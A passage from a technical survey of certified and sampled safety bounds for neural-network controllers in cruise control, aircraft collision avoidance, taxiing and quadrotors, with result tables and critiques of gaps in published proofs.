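| Start set | Height 5 to 9, speed −1 to 1 | Gap 3 to 10 m, own speed 26 to 32 m/s | Both from −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Unsafe set | The ball stops bouncing | The car passes the position of the one ahead | Outside the range from which it can recover |
| Actions | Hit the ball or wait | Accelerate or brake at 1 m/s² | Push left, push right or wait |
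| Horizon | 20 steps | 7 steps | 6 steps |
| Lowest failure bound | 0 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| Highest failure bound | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.057 |

The lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s. Each column has one start set, but the failure bound can vary greatly with how the program divides the states. For the bouncing ball, the program proves that failure is impossible when using octagons, but gives a failure bound of 63 percent when using rectangles with otherwise identical settings.

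Bacci and Parker varied three settings in their cruise-control experiments. They used cells shaped as rectangles, octagons or more general shapes fitted to the network's decisions. They allowed the probability of an action to vary by at most 0.5 or 0.33 within a cell. They also tried a shortcut called merging, in which the program replaces a new cell with an older one that entirely contains it.

| Cell shape | 0.5, merged | 0.5, not merged | 0.33, merged | 0.33, not merged |
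|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| General shapes | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.038 |

The best setting, in the second row on the right, took 152 minutes and gave a certified safety bound of 96.9 percent. The fitted shapes did worse, although they were supposed to follow the network more closely. Bacci and Parker suspect this is because the shapes group large regions together, which eventually overlap with the unsafe set.

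Errors build up in two ways. After each step, the program encloses the possible next states in a new shape, which is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from that enlarged shape. The recursion also uses the upper bound on the probability of each action at every step. Suppose that the network's probability of accelerating varies between 0.2 and 0.5 within each cell, and that a crash requires seven accelerations in a row. The recursion uses 0.5 every time, which gives a crash probability of 0.5⁷, or 0.8 percent. If the true probability of accelerating is 0.2 at every step, the chance of a crash is 0.0013 percent, about 600 times lower. Smaller cells reduce both errors but take longer to compute, and the horizons in the table are typically the longest that the program could handle in three hours.

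The cruise-control horizon is also very short in seconds. A car that starts 3 metres behind at 32 m/s closes the gap at 4 m/s. Even if it brakes immediately, it reaches the lead car after 0.84 seconds, so a failure bound of 3.1 percent is only possible if the seven steps take less time than that. If the car accelerates throughout, it reaches the lead car after 0.69 seconds. If the seven steps take less than 0.69 seconds, no crash can occur within the horizon and the whole 3.1 percent is approximation error. A bound for a longer drive would need a different start set, since braking from 32 to 28 m/s uses up 8 metres of the gap.

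(The printed formula for the highest probability of an action appears to contain an error. It should combine the action's highest score with the lowest scores x of the others, but it uses 1 − x instead of x. This can give a value below the true probability. The program may use the correct formula.)

### Aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. These systems look up their advice in a table that is too large to store easily on certified aircraft hardware. A neural network can replace the table with a thousandth of the storage, but someone then has to show that its advice is safe between the points that engineers have tested.

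*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) follows every possible encounter under bounded aircraft dynamics. Relaxing the bounds reveals potentially unsafe encounters. This kind of analysis treats a very unlikely series of accelerations the same as a common one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives each acceleration a probability and bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision.

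The aircraft model uses VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on the vertical advice in ACAS X. It has nine possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. Each network scores all nine advisories, and the system issues the highest-scoring one.

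| | Encounter model |
|---|---|
| State variables | Relative altitude, both vertical speeds, seconds until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, previous advisory |
| Start set | All modelled states with 40 seconds left: relative altitude up to 8,000 feet either way, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second either way |
| Unsafe set | Less than 100 feet of vertical separation when the countdown reaches zero |
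| Horizon | 40 steps of one second |
| Other aircraft | Accelerates by −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability |
| Own aircraft, no alert | Accelerates by −g/3, 0 or g/3 with almost equal probability |
| Own aircraft, after an alert | Accelerates in the advised direction with probability 0.8, in the opposite direction with probability 0.2, after a delay of one second |

The program begins with a single cell and uses ReluVal, a tool that bounds network outputs, to list the advisories possible in it. If there are several, it splits the cell and repeats the check, down to a minimum size. The recursion then works backward from the end of the countdown. At each step it takes the most dangerous advisory on the list and, for each combination of accelerations, the most dangerous cell the aircraft could reach.

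The second choice causes most of the error. Katz and colleagues measured this on a smaller version in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second. They split a cell further if the failure bounds of the cells it might reach differed by more than a threshold.

| Splitting rule | Cells | Time | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| By advisory only | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
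| Threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Threshold 0.005, plus splits where advisories differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The networks and the encounter are the same in every row. Errors in altitude accumulate over 40 steps, so a useful bound requires more than knowing exactly where the advice changes. A typical small cell in the full model is 7.8 feet high. If each step puts the aircraft one such cell closer to danger than it really is, the error after 40 steps is 312 feet, more than the 200-foot height of the collision zone. The program therefore places its smallest cells along the paths that lead to a collision. A uniform grid of cells that small would have needed 236 million of them.

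For the full model, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every start state, which gives a certified success probability of 93.95 percent. The collision bound is highest in a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473, for a certified success probability of 95.27 percent.

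The collision-avoidance system's failure probability of 6 percent applies to each encounter, not to each flight or flight hour, and in every run another aircraft is already on course to pass within 500 feet horizontally. The pilot model is also pessimistic. Without an alert, the aircraft's vertical speed changes by about 11 feet per second, up or down, in two out of three seconds. If that continued for 40 seconds, the vertical speed would have a standard deviation of about 55 feet per second, or 3,300 feet per minute.

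Katz and colleagues also computed the collision probability for the original table and simulated 1,000 encounters from each starting point they tested. Both gave slightly lower probabilities than those proved for the networks. Much of the 6 percent therefore seems to come from the encounter model, and little from replacing the table with networks.

In other respects, the model is too optimistic. It samples the pilot's response independently every second, so the chance of five wrong responses in a row is only 0.03 percent. A real pilot who misunderstands an advisory may well continue in the wrong direction for that long. The model also checks vertical separation only when the countdown reaches zero, although two aircraft on similar courses could stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for many more seconds. The proved 6.05 percent therefore does not cover every encounter that a pilot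 would consider more favourable than the modelled one.

### Taxiing and braking from camera images

Two recent studies extend these methods to controllers that take input from a camera or another sensor, but they do not lower the bounds above. The best of these are still the 3.1 percent failure bound from 2022 for cruise control and the 6.05 percent bound from 2021 for aircraft encounters.

A camera image has too many variables to divide into cells. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) instead measure how often the network is wrong. One of their examples is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that uses images to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on the taxiway. For every possible state of the aircraft, they count how often the network returns each estimate on a set of recorded images. These frequencies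 become the transition probabilities of a finite model. A standard program can solve this model regardless of the network's size.

Lighting makes a big difference. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition and connect them. For a stretch in bright light followed by a dark one, the failure probabilities are

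b = b₁ + A₁b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ list the probability of failure during each stretch for every starting state, and the matrix A₁ contains the probabilities of ending the first stretch in each safe state. This step adds no interval error because the model has finitely many states and the calculation tracks all of them. The team also derives rules that bound the failure probability when the order of the conditions is unknown.

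The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images, so the result is exact for the estimated model but is not a certified bound for the aircraft. The model also treats the network's errors in successive images as independent given the state. Glare that causes network errors for several seconds would violate this assumption.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, check whether a crash is possible instead of computing its probability. They replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from each state and from additional inputs representing physical conditions such as lighting, each within a known range. If a cell passes, no combination of conditions in these ranges leads to failure within the horizon, even if the conditions change at every step, though this guarantee covers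 only the modelled camera.

Their program limits the build-up of errors by combining several methods. It first looks for crashes by simulation. For the remaining cells, it calculates the reachable sets forward step by step and splits any cells that fail the safety check. If this is not enough, it calculates several steps at once, which preserves relations between variables that separate steps would lose. It can also calculate backwards from the unsafe states and show that the forward and backward sets do not overlap.

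On an emergency-braking task with grey images, this program settled every cell, while the best earlier program left 38 percent of the state space unsettled. On the colour version it settled over 80 percent. The program also counts a cell as settled when it finds a crash there, so a settled cell may be unsafe. For aircraft taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only how closely the generated images match held-out ones, so the study has no safety result for that task.

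## Quadrotor and aircraft models over a fixed number of steps

A full model of a quadrotor has about twelve state variables, far too many for a fine grid of cells. For models of this size, researchers mostly use polynomials instead of a grid, or statistics from simulated flights instead of a proof. Their guarantees usually cover a fixed number of steps, which can amount to less than a second of flight.

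### An allowance for every step

A stochastic barrier function B bounds the probability that a run enters the unsafe set within N steps. It has to meet four conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. B(x) ≤ η in every start state.
3. B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
4. From every safe state x, the average of B at the next step is at most B(x) + β.

A RASM has to fall on average outside the target, whereas B may rise by up to β at each step. To get the bound, follow a run until it enters the unsafe set or completes N steps. The average of B is at most η at the start and rises by at most β per step, so at the end it is at most η + Nβ. B is at least 1 in unsafe states and never negative, so, as in the RASM proof, the probability of failure cannot exceed this average:

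P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ η + Nβ

In the version where the cart keeps running after it reaches the buffer, a gust still pushes it from there to mark 1 with probability 0.2. The function B(x) = (4ˣ − 1)/63 is 0 at the buffer and 1 at the drop. Its expected change in one step is 0 from marks 1 and 2, and 0.2 × 3/63, or 0.0095, from the buffer. A run that starts at the buffer therefore fails within ten steps with probability at most 0.095, while the true probability is 0.058. At 105 steps the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, while the true probability is about 0.54. The bound adds the full 0.0095 at every step, even when the cart is at mark 1 or 2, where the expected increase is 0.

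### Polynomials and sums of squares

Researchers often look for B among polynomials, because a computer can prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The method also works on a limited set. For example, x + 1 is nonnegative whenever 1 − x² is, because

x + 1 = ½(x + 1)² + ½(1 − x²)

Semidefinite programming, a standard type of optimisation, finds such decompositions and the best coefficients of B at the same time. Gaussian noise causes no difficulty, because averaging a polynomial over the noise gives another polynomial. For example, if v has mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of (y + v)² is y² + σ².

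The limiting factor is the number of polynomial coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients in two variables and 210 in six, while one of degree 8 in eight variables has 12,870.

### Networks that imitate a whole robot

Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, applied stochastic barrier functions to neural networks that predict a robot's next state from its current one. Each network models the controller and the physics together. The team trained the networks on recordings of simulated robots run by expert controllers. For the Husky, a wheeled robot, the controller was itself a neural network. The proofs cover the trained network with added Gaussian noise, but not the difference between that network and the simulator.

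A neural network isn't a polynomial, so the program divides the safe set into regions and encloses the network between two linear functions on each one. It then requires the fourth condition to hold for every next state between the two. If the resulting bound is below 95 percent, the program adds a safety controller. In each region where B could rise too much, the safety controller applies a constant extra control that pushes the next state toward the lowest point of B.

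The table gives the results for the finest division of each model. All bounds are for safety only.

| System | State dimension | Hidden layers | Safe set | Start set | Certified safety | With the added controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 of 64 units | Within 12° of upright, speed in [−1, 1] | Within 5° of upright | 99.5% | Not needed |
| Pendulum | 2 | 5 of 64 | Same | Same | 49.2% | 95.1% |
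| Cart with a pole | 4 | 2 of 128 | Position in [−1, 1], pole within 12° | Pole within 5° | 33.1% | 99.7% |
| Husky | 4 | 2 of 256 | Sideways position in [−1, 1] | Within 0.1 of the origin | 38.4% | 95.1% |
| Husky | 5 | 1 of 512 | Sideways position in [−0.5, 0.5] | Within 0.1 of the origin | 0% | 95.1% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6 | 1 of 512 | Sines of both angles in [−0.6, 0.6] | Within 0.1 of the origin in the sines and cosines | 8.8% | 95.1% |

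The paper doesn't state the horizon N, but it can be worked out from the reported numbers. For the five-layer pendulum, β is 0.458 and the bound is 0.492. With two steps, the formula would give at most 1 − 2 × 0.458 = 0.084, so N must be 1. The other rows without the added controller also fit only N = 1. For the Husky, one step is 0.1 seconds.

With the added controller, the short horizon matters much less. In these cases β is 10⁻⁶, so a thousand steps, or 100 seconds for the Husky, would lower the bound by only 0.1 percentage points. However, the program then certifies the neural controller plus a table of corrections, not just the neural controller. On the cart with a pole, every region needed a correction. On a two-layer pendulum, every region needed one when there were 120 regions, but only 24 percent did when there were 480.

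The low values in the middle of the table are a poor measure of how safe the networks are. With 480 regions, the pendulum's bound is 99.5 percent for one hidden layer, 91.9 for two, 78.8 for three and 12.4 for five, although all four networks model the same pendulum. The bound drops only because the linear functions enclose a deeper network less tightly.

The acrobot result has a more basic problem, because no real acrobot can be in any of the certified states. The model's variables include the sine and cosine of each angle, and the published ranges limit the cosines to [−0.1, 0.1] and the sines to [−0.6, 0.6]. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1, but within these ranges they add up to at most 0.37. The acrobot, the largest system in the study, therefore has no usable bound.

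### Barriers with one value per cell

Some safe sets have shapes that a single polynomial fits poorly. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a neural network as B. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) uses cells again and gives B a constant value on each. The fourth condition then becomes a set of linear inequalities, one for each cell and each possible set of transition probabilities. Backward recursion also assigns values to cells, but it recomputes them at every step, while the barrier's values stay fixed.

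All results in the 2024 paper are for safety over ten steps. On a neural-network model of a pendulum, the piecewise barrier certifies a safety probability of at least 99.9 percent in under a minute. The neural barrier reaches the same level but takes over an hour. The larger models are linearised quadrotors whose controllers switch between modes and are not neural.

| Quadrotor model | State dimension | Cells | Piecewise barrier | Best polynomial barrier |
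|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex safe set | 6 | 46,656 | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Non-convex safe set | 6 | 46,656 | 90.0% | 0% |
| Full horizontal motion | 8 | 128,000 | 56.0% | 0% |

The eight-variable computation took about eleven hours. A 2026 version of the quadrotor model uses a time step of 0.01 seconds, at which ten steps last 0.1 seconds.

### One function per step

A single barrier has to use the same β for all steps. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, from March 2026, removes this restriction by using a separate function R(x, i) for each number i of steps left. R(x, i) approximates the probability of reaching the target safely within i steps. It plays the same role as K in the recursion over cells, but is a polynomial on the whole state space.

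Polynomials can't reproduce these probabilities exactly. With no steps left, for instance, the probability jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target. The conditions therefore contain allowances αᵢ and βᵢ, all at least zero:

- In the target, R(x, i) ≤ 1 + αᵢ.
- In the unsafe set, R(x, i) ≤ αᵢ.
- In all other states, R(x, 0) ≤ α₀, and for i ≥ 1, R(x, i) − αᵢ ≤ E[R(x′, i − 1)] − αᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ.
- In every start state, R(x, H) ≥ γ, where H is the horizon.

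The reach-avoid probability within H steps is then at least γ − α_H − (β₁ + … + β_H).

The proof is by induction on i, starting at i = 0. Let Vᵢ(x) be the true probability of success within i steps. The first two conditions and the limit on R(x, 0) give V₀(x) ≥ R(x, 0) − α₀ everywhere. Now suppose V at i − 1 is at least R minus its allowances. V at i is the average of V at i − 1 over the next state, and the third condition lets R at i exceed the corresponding average of R at i − 1 by at most the new allowance, so the inequality also holds at i. Applying this step H times gives the bound. Each βᵢ now needs to be only as large as step i requires.

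The March method finds all H + 1 polynomials in a single optimisation, and its computing time grows with the cube of H + 1. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, November 2026) splits this optimisation into a sequence of small problems. The program first finds R(x, 0) and R(x, 1), fixes them, then finds R(x, 2), and so on. Computing time then grows in proportion to the horizon, and memory use does not grow with it.

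The drawback is that the program has to choose the early polynomials before it computes the last one, which is the only one that appears in the condition on the start set. To guide the choice, the program makes each polynomial as large as possible at sampled states, which are either spread evenly over the safe set or taken from simulated runs. A bad sample can lower the final bound but can't invalidate it, because the samples affect only the objective, not the conditions.

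### Two seconds of an aircraft, a fifth of a second of a quadrotor

The aircraft model describes a 1.9-kilogram aircraft at an airspeed of 13.5 metres per second. Its variables are the deviations of forward speed, vertical speed and pitch rate from their values in steady flight. The quadrotor model has a position, speed, tilt and tilt rate in each of two horizontal directions.

| | Aircraft | Quadrotor |
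|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 3 | 8 |
| Safe set or state range | All variables in [1, 3] | Forward position in [−0.5, 4], forward speed in [−0.5, 1.5], tilt in [−0.1, 0.1] |
| Start set | Forward speed and pitch rate in [1.5, 1.6], vertical speed in [2.5, 2.6] | Not listed |
| Target set | Forward speed in [2.7, 3], others in [1, 3] | Not listed |
| Disturbance per step | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 |
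| Time step | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Horizon | 20 steps, 2 s | 20 steps, 0.2 s |
| Published bound, given controller | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Published bound, controller found with the certificate | 0.985 | 0.978 |

The given controller for the aircraft is a standard linear design, and the controllers that the program finds are polynomials of degree 2. Both models are linear, so the averages in the third condition are easy to compute. Because none of the controllers is a neural network, these results serve only as a comparison for neural controllers.

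The quadrotor's horizon is also very short. At the highest forward speed, it covers about 0.3 units in 0.2 seconds, ignoring noise. A tilt of 0.1 radians can change its speed by only about 0.2 in that time. The target must therefore be very close to the start, and the bound does not cover a flight across a room.

In the November results for a given controller over 20 steps, the new certificates do far better than a single function on the aircraft model.

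| Certificate | Polynomial degree | Published bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single function | 12 | 0.086 | 27 s |
| One per step, all at once | 8 | 0.886 | 717 s |
| One per step, in sequence | 12 | 0.856 | 147 s |
| One per step, in sequence | 20 | 0.956 | 685 s |

The text of the November paper gives degree 12 for the bound of 0.956, but its tables list the same bound and running time under degree 20, so the text is probably wrong. At equal degree, the bound still rises from 0.086 to 0.856, so most of the improvement remains.

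The all-at-once method ran out of memory at degree 10 on the aircraft and even at degree 2 on the eight-variable quadrotor. For the method at degree 6 on the aircraft, the two papers report similar results at 20 steps (0.82 and 0.826) but different ones at 30 steps, where the March paper reports 0.99 and the November paper reports 0.846.

### Gaps in the published conditions

The proof for polynomial reach-avoid certificates has a gap. The second condition requires R to stay between 0 and αᵢ on the unsafe set, which in these problems should be everything outside a bounded box. A polynomial bounded everywhere outside a box must be constant, which is useless here because γ could then never exceed α_H. The published polynomials can therefore satisfy the condition only on a limited unsafe region around the box. Gaussian noise can carry the state past that region to where R may be very large.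 Such values raise the average on the right-hand side of the third condition and make it easier to satisfy than it should be. Barrier functions avoid this problem because they must be large on the unsafe set, and polynomials can grow without limit.

A two-variable benchmark in both papers shows that this is more than a technicality, or else that its description contains an error. The equations are

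x₁′ = 0.75x₁ + 0.15x₂ + noise and x₂′ = −0.15x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise

with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each noise term. One start state is (1.7, −0.1), the target has x₁ between −0.2 and 0.2, and x₂ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. After two steps, x₂ has a mean of −0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.113, so it is below −0.5 with probability 0.08. The run is still far from the target after one step, with x₁ near 1.26. Success from this state therefore has a probability of at most 0.92. The March paper publishes a lower bound of 0.95 and the November paper one of 0.995. Even the March simulations succeeded in only 96 percent of runs.

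The March formula for a single function over a fixed horizon gives an incorrect lower bound for the cart. Without allowances, the true long-run probabilities of 0.952 from mark 1 and 0.762 from mark 2 meet all its conditions. The formula then gives 0.762 as a lower bound from mark 2 for any number of steps, but the probability of reaching the target from there within two steps is only 0.64. The formula lacks a condition that limits R when no steps are left. If the November comparison uses the same formula, its 0.086 for the aircraft may be too high, and the advantage of the newer certificates would then be larger than the comparison shows.

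For joint synthesis, the printed condition only bounds the average change in R from above, but the proof needs that change to be greater than zero. The code may well use the correct condition. Anyone who wants to rely on the 0.978 for the quadrotor could hold the synthesised controller fixed and verify it as a given controller, using noise with a known maximum and an unsafe region wide enough that no jump can pass over it. Until someone does this, the published bounds for the aircraft and quadrotor are not established.

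### Neural quadrotors and sampled flights

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a neural controller with two hidden layers of 32 units for a larger quadrotor model with ten variables. It proves that the controlled system is contracting, meaning that its trajectories converge toward one another. The proof covers a fixed region of states. In simulation, some trajectories left this region, but the controller brought them back. The model has no random disturbance, so there is no reach-avoid probability to compare.

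For models with twelve variables and random disturbances, the available guarantees come from samples. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) computes a tube that contains an entire new quadcopter flight with a stated probability. If the tube misses every obstacle and ends in the target, that probability is also a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability for a randomly drawn start. The paper reports the tubes, so a user would still have to compare them with a map of obstacles and targets.

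The method treats the simulator as a black box. It first simulates tens of thousands of flights and trains small neural networks to predict the state at each time step from the start state. It then computes every state that these networks can predict from the start set, which gives a first tube. This tube is too narrow because the predictions have errors and the noise is random. To find out how much to widen it, the program simulates 20,000 new flights and records one number for each, the largest prediction error at any time. (Errors in different variables tend to occur together. The program therefore measures them along their main directions of variation, which keeps the widened tube smaller.)

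The widening follows a rule from conformal inference, a statistical method that uses only the ranking of the errors. If the 20,000 flights and one new flight are independent draws from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds all the others with probability 1 in 20,001. A tube that allows for the largest recorded error therefore contains the new flight with at least 99.99 percent probability. This argument doesn't use the equations of motion or depend on the number of variables.

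| | Hovering | Reaching a sequence of goals |
|---|---|---|
| State dimension | 12 | 12 |
| Time covered | 100 steps of 0.05 s, or 5 s | Steps 500 to 5,000 at 0.001 s each, or from 0.5 s to 5 s |
| Disturbance | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 on positions and speeds, 0.01 on angles and angular speeds | Same |
| Start states | Drawn uniformly from the start set | Same |
| Flights used to widen the tube | 20,000 | 20,000 |
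| Probability of staying in the tube | 99.99% | 99.99% |

The controller in the second experiment comes from earlier work on training neural networks for tasks with several goals. Its guarantee is of a different kind from the one for the eight-variable quadrotor, but it covers 4.5 seconds of flight rather than 0.2, for a system with more variables, and has a higher probability.

### What a confidence level adds

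The 99.99 percent is an average over random draws of both the 20,000 recorded flights and the new flight. A user has only one set of recorded flights, which may by chance contain no large errors. If the true probability of leaving the tube is q, all 20,000 flights stay inside with probability (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.135 for q = 0.0001. About one set of flights in seven therefore produces a tube that holds less than 99.99 percent of future flights, and the user cannot tell from the data whether this has happened.

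A confidence level makes this risk explicit. Setting (1 − q)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.00015, so the tube contains at least 99.985 percent of flights with 95 percent confidence. This means that if many teams repeated the procedure with new samples, about one in twenty would get a tube that contains less than 99.985 percent of flights. Scenario methods, which choose a certificate or tube that fits all sampled cases, also give guarantees with both a probability and a confidence level. For example, the ten-variable certificates that Kong and colleagues tested at random states have a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. A proved bound has no confidence level because the proof does not depend on a sample.

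The guarantees differ more in how they treat start states. A certified bound holds for the worst start state, but the tube's 99.99 percent is an average over all of them. The flights that leave the tube could all begin in the same corner of the start set, and in twelve dimensions that corner can be wide. If the start set is a box, a smaller box with 46 percent of its width in every variable has only 0.01 percent of its volume, so every flight from the smaller box could leave the tube without contradicting the guarantee.

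The guarantee also assumes that real flights have the same error distribution as the simulated ones. Hashemi and colleagues can allow for a difference of up to τ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. To guarantee a probability of δ, they widen the tube as if for δ + τ. On a car powertrain with 27 variables, they assume that the real noise has 20 percent more variance than the simulated noise and show that τ = 0.04 covers this, so they widen the tube as if for 99 percent to guarantee 95 percent.

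For the quadcopter they set τ to zero, and a probability of 99.99 percent leaves little alternative. Because δ + τ must stay below 1, even an unlimited number of simulated flights would only allow a difference below 0.0001, and 20,000 flights allow practically none. The increase in noise that the powertrain guarantee tolerates would void the quadcopter guarantee.

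## Probabilities, horizons and dimensions side by side

The table lists the main results so far in order of state dimension. The bounds are for reach-avoid unless marked as safety. A dagger (†) marks a published value whose proof has a gap, and a dash marks a missing time.

| System | State dimension | Controller | Disturbance | Horizon | Certified bound | Failure bound | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
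| Pendulum, Žikelić and colleagues | 2 | Neural | Bounded | Infinite | 92.1% | 7.9% | Up to 3 hours |
| Pendulum, Badings and colleagues | 2 | Neural | Bounded | Infinite | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 137 s |
| Hanging pendulum, Kong and colleagues | 2 | Neural | Brownian | Infinite | 95% | 5% | 291 s |
| Triple integrator, Badings and colleagues | 3 | Neural | Bounded | Infinite | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 454 s |
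| Planar robot, Badings and colleagues | 3 | Neural | Bounded | Infinite | 99.99% | 0.01% | 400 s |
| XV-15 aircraft, Kong and colleagues | 3 | Neural | Brownian | Infinite | 95% | 5% | 22.8 hours |
| Aircraft, Mazouz and colleagues | 3 | Linear | Gaussian | 20 steps, 2 s | 95.6%† | 4.4%† | 685 s |
| Drone, Badings and colleagues | 4 | Neural | Bounded | Infinite | 99.99% | 0.01% | Up to 90 minutes |
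| Cruise control, Bacci and Parker | 4 | Neural, with random actions | None outside the controller | 7 steps, under 0.84 s | 96.9%, safety | 3.1% | 152 minutes |
| Aircraft encounter, Katz and colleagues | 4, plus the previous advisory | Neural | Random accelerations | 40 steps, 40 s | 93.95%, safety | 6.05% | About 10 days |
| Husky robot, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues | 5 | Neural, with corrections | Gaussian | 1 step, 0.1 s | 95.1%, safety | 4.9% | – |
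| Geometric Brownian motion, Kong and colleagues | 5 | Formula | Brownian | Infinite | 95% | 5% | 32 hours |
| Quadrotor, *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* | 8 | Switches between modes | Random noise | 10 steps | 56.0%, safety | 44.0% | About 11 hours |
| Quadrotor, Mazouz and colleagues | 8 | Not neural | Gaussian | 20 steps, 0.2 s | 95.2%† | 4.8%† | – |
| Quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues | 12 | Neural | Gaussian | 4,500 steps, 4.5 s | 99.99%, from samples | 0.01% | – |

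### Probability and dimension

Only models with two or three variables have certified bounds above 99.99 percent. The four-variable drone reaches exactly 99.99 percent, and the best proved bound for models with five or more variables is about 95 percent. The twelve-variable quadcopter has a higher value, but it is estimated from samples and averaged over start states.

Researchers chose many of these probabilities in advance, including the 95 percent for the five-variable system, so they aren't evidence that larger systems fail more often. The effect of dimension is clearer in the computing times. With the probability fixed at 95 percent, Kong and colleagues' program took about 8,000 times as long on geometric Brownian motion with five variables as with two. At 99.99 percent, Badings and colleagues' method took between 51 and 138 seconds on average for the two-variable tasks and between 400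 and 509 seconds for the three-variable ones. Computation for the drone took up to 90 minutes, and half of the attempts failed.

Under a time limit, a higher cost can lead to a lower bound. Mazouz and colleagues tested two models of heat flow between rooms, one with two variables and one with three, over ten steps. With polynomials of degree 4, both models had a bound of 0.467, but the computation took 11 seconds for two variables and 685 for three. Within the limit of 1,000 seconds, the program got to degree 24 and a bound of 0.976 on the smaller model, but only to degree 6 and 0.716 on the larger one. Dimension can't be the only cause, though, because the aircraft model also has three variables and took only 3 seconds at degree 4. (All these bounds share the gap in the proof, so they are better evidence about cost than about probability.)

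### The cost of a grid

A grid with 1,000 points on each axis has 10⁶ points in two dimensions, 10¹² in four and 10³⁶ in twelve. A computer that checks a billion points per second would finish the two-dimensional grid in a millisecond, the four-dimensional grid in 17 minutes and the twelve-dimensional grid in about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

With only ten points per axis, the twelve-dimensional grid also has a trillion points. But each cell then spans a tenth of the state space's width in every dimension, which may be farther than the system moves in one step. On the cart's rail, cells that wide made the bound zero.

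The number of grid cells grows quickly with dimension, even with the coarser settings that Badings and colleagues chose for larger systems. Their check depends on τ, the largest distance from a state to its grid point, measured by adding up the differences in all variables. Keeping the same τ in higher dimensions therefore requires narrower cells. They started with a τ of 0.01 for two variables, 0.04 for three and 0.06 for four, which gives about 20,000 cells for the pendulum, 422,000 for the triple integrator and 1.3 million for the drone. With the pendulum's τ, the drone would have started with 1.6 billion cells.

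Refinement also takes more computation in higher dimensions. Splitting a cell into ten parts along each axis produces 100 new cells in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. The program therefore allows at most ten parts per axis in two dimensions, four parts in three dimensions and two parts in four dimensions, so it never replaces a cell with more than 100 new ones. It also has to average over the disturbance at every grid point. On the triple integrator it divides the disturbance into 216 pieces, so one pass over the full initial grid takes about 91 million evaluations of the certificate.

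Polynomial certificates avoid the grid, but a degree-8 polynomial in twelve variables has 125,970 coefficients. The bounds above often needed a higher degree than that with only three variables.

### What a longer deadline changes

As with the cart, a longer deadline can raise a reach-avoid probability but not lower it, because every run that reaches the target within ten steps also reaches it within twenty. The reverse is true of safety probabilities.

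With polynomials of degree 8, Mazouz and colleagues report that the reach-avoid bound for the aircraft model rises from 0.486 for ten steps to 0.746 for twenty and 0.776 for thirty. The aircraft starts well outside its target, so some runs may need more than one second to reach it.

A computed lower bound can fall as the horizon grows, even though the true probability can't. On a two-variable system in the same paper, a single polynomial of degree 20 gives a bound of 0.746 for ten steps and 0.726 for twenty. If the ten-step bound is valid, it also holds for twenty steps, so a user can ignore the 0.726.

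Safety bounds carry over only to shorter horizons. The cruise-control bound of 96.9 percent for seven steps also holds for five, but it gives almost no information about a drive of a thousand steps. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing at each step stays safe with probability 99.0 percent over ten steps, 90.5 percent over a hundred and 36.8 percent over a thousand. Mazouz and colleagues found that bounds from a single barrier function often became useless over long horizons, while bounds from certificates that change over time remained more useful.

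### Infinite horizons on short tasks

A reach-avoid run ends at the target, so a guarantee with an infinite horizon may cover very little operating time. On the pendulum with bounded noise, a simple controller can reach the target within ten steps of 0.05 seconds each, so the guarantee may cover only half a second. The aircraft encounter has a finite horizon but lasts 40 seconds.

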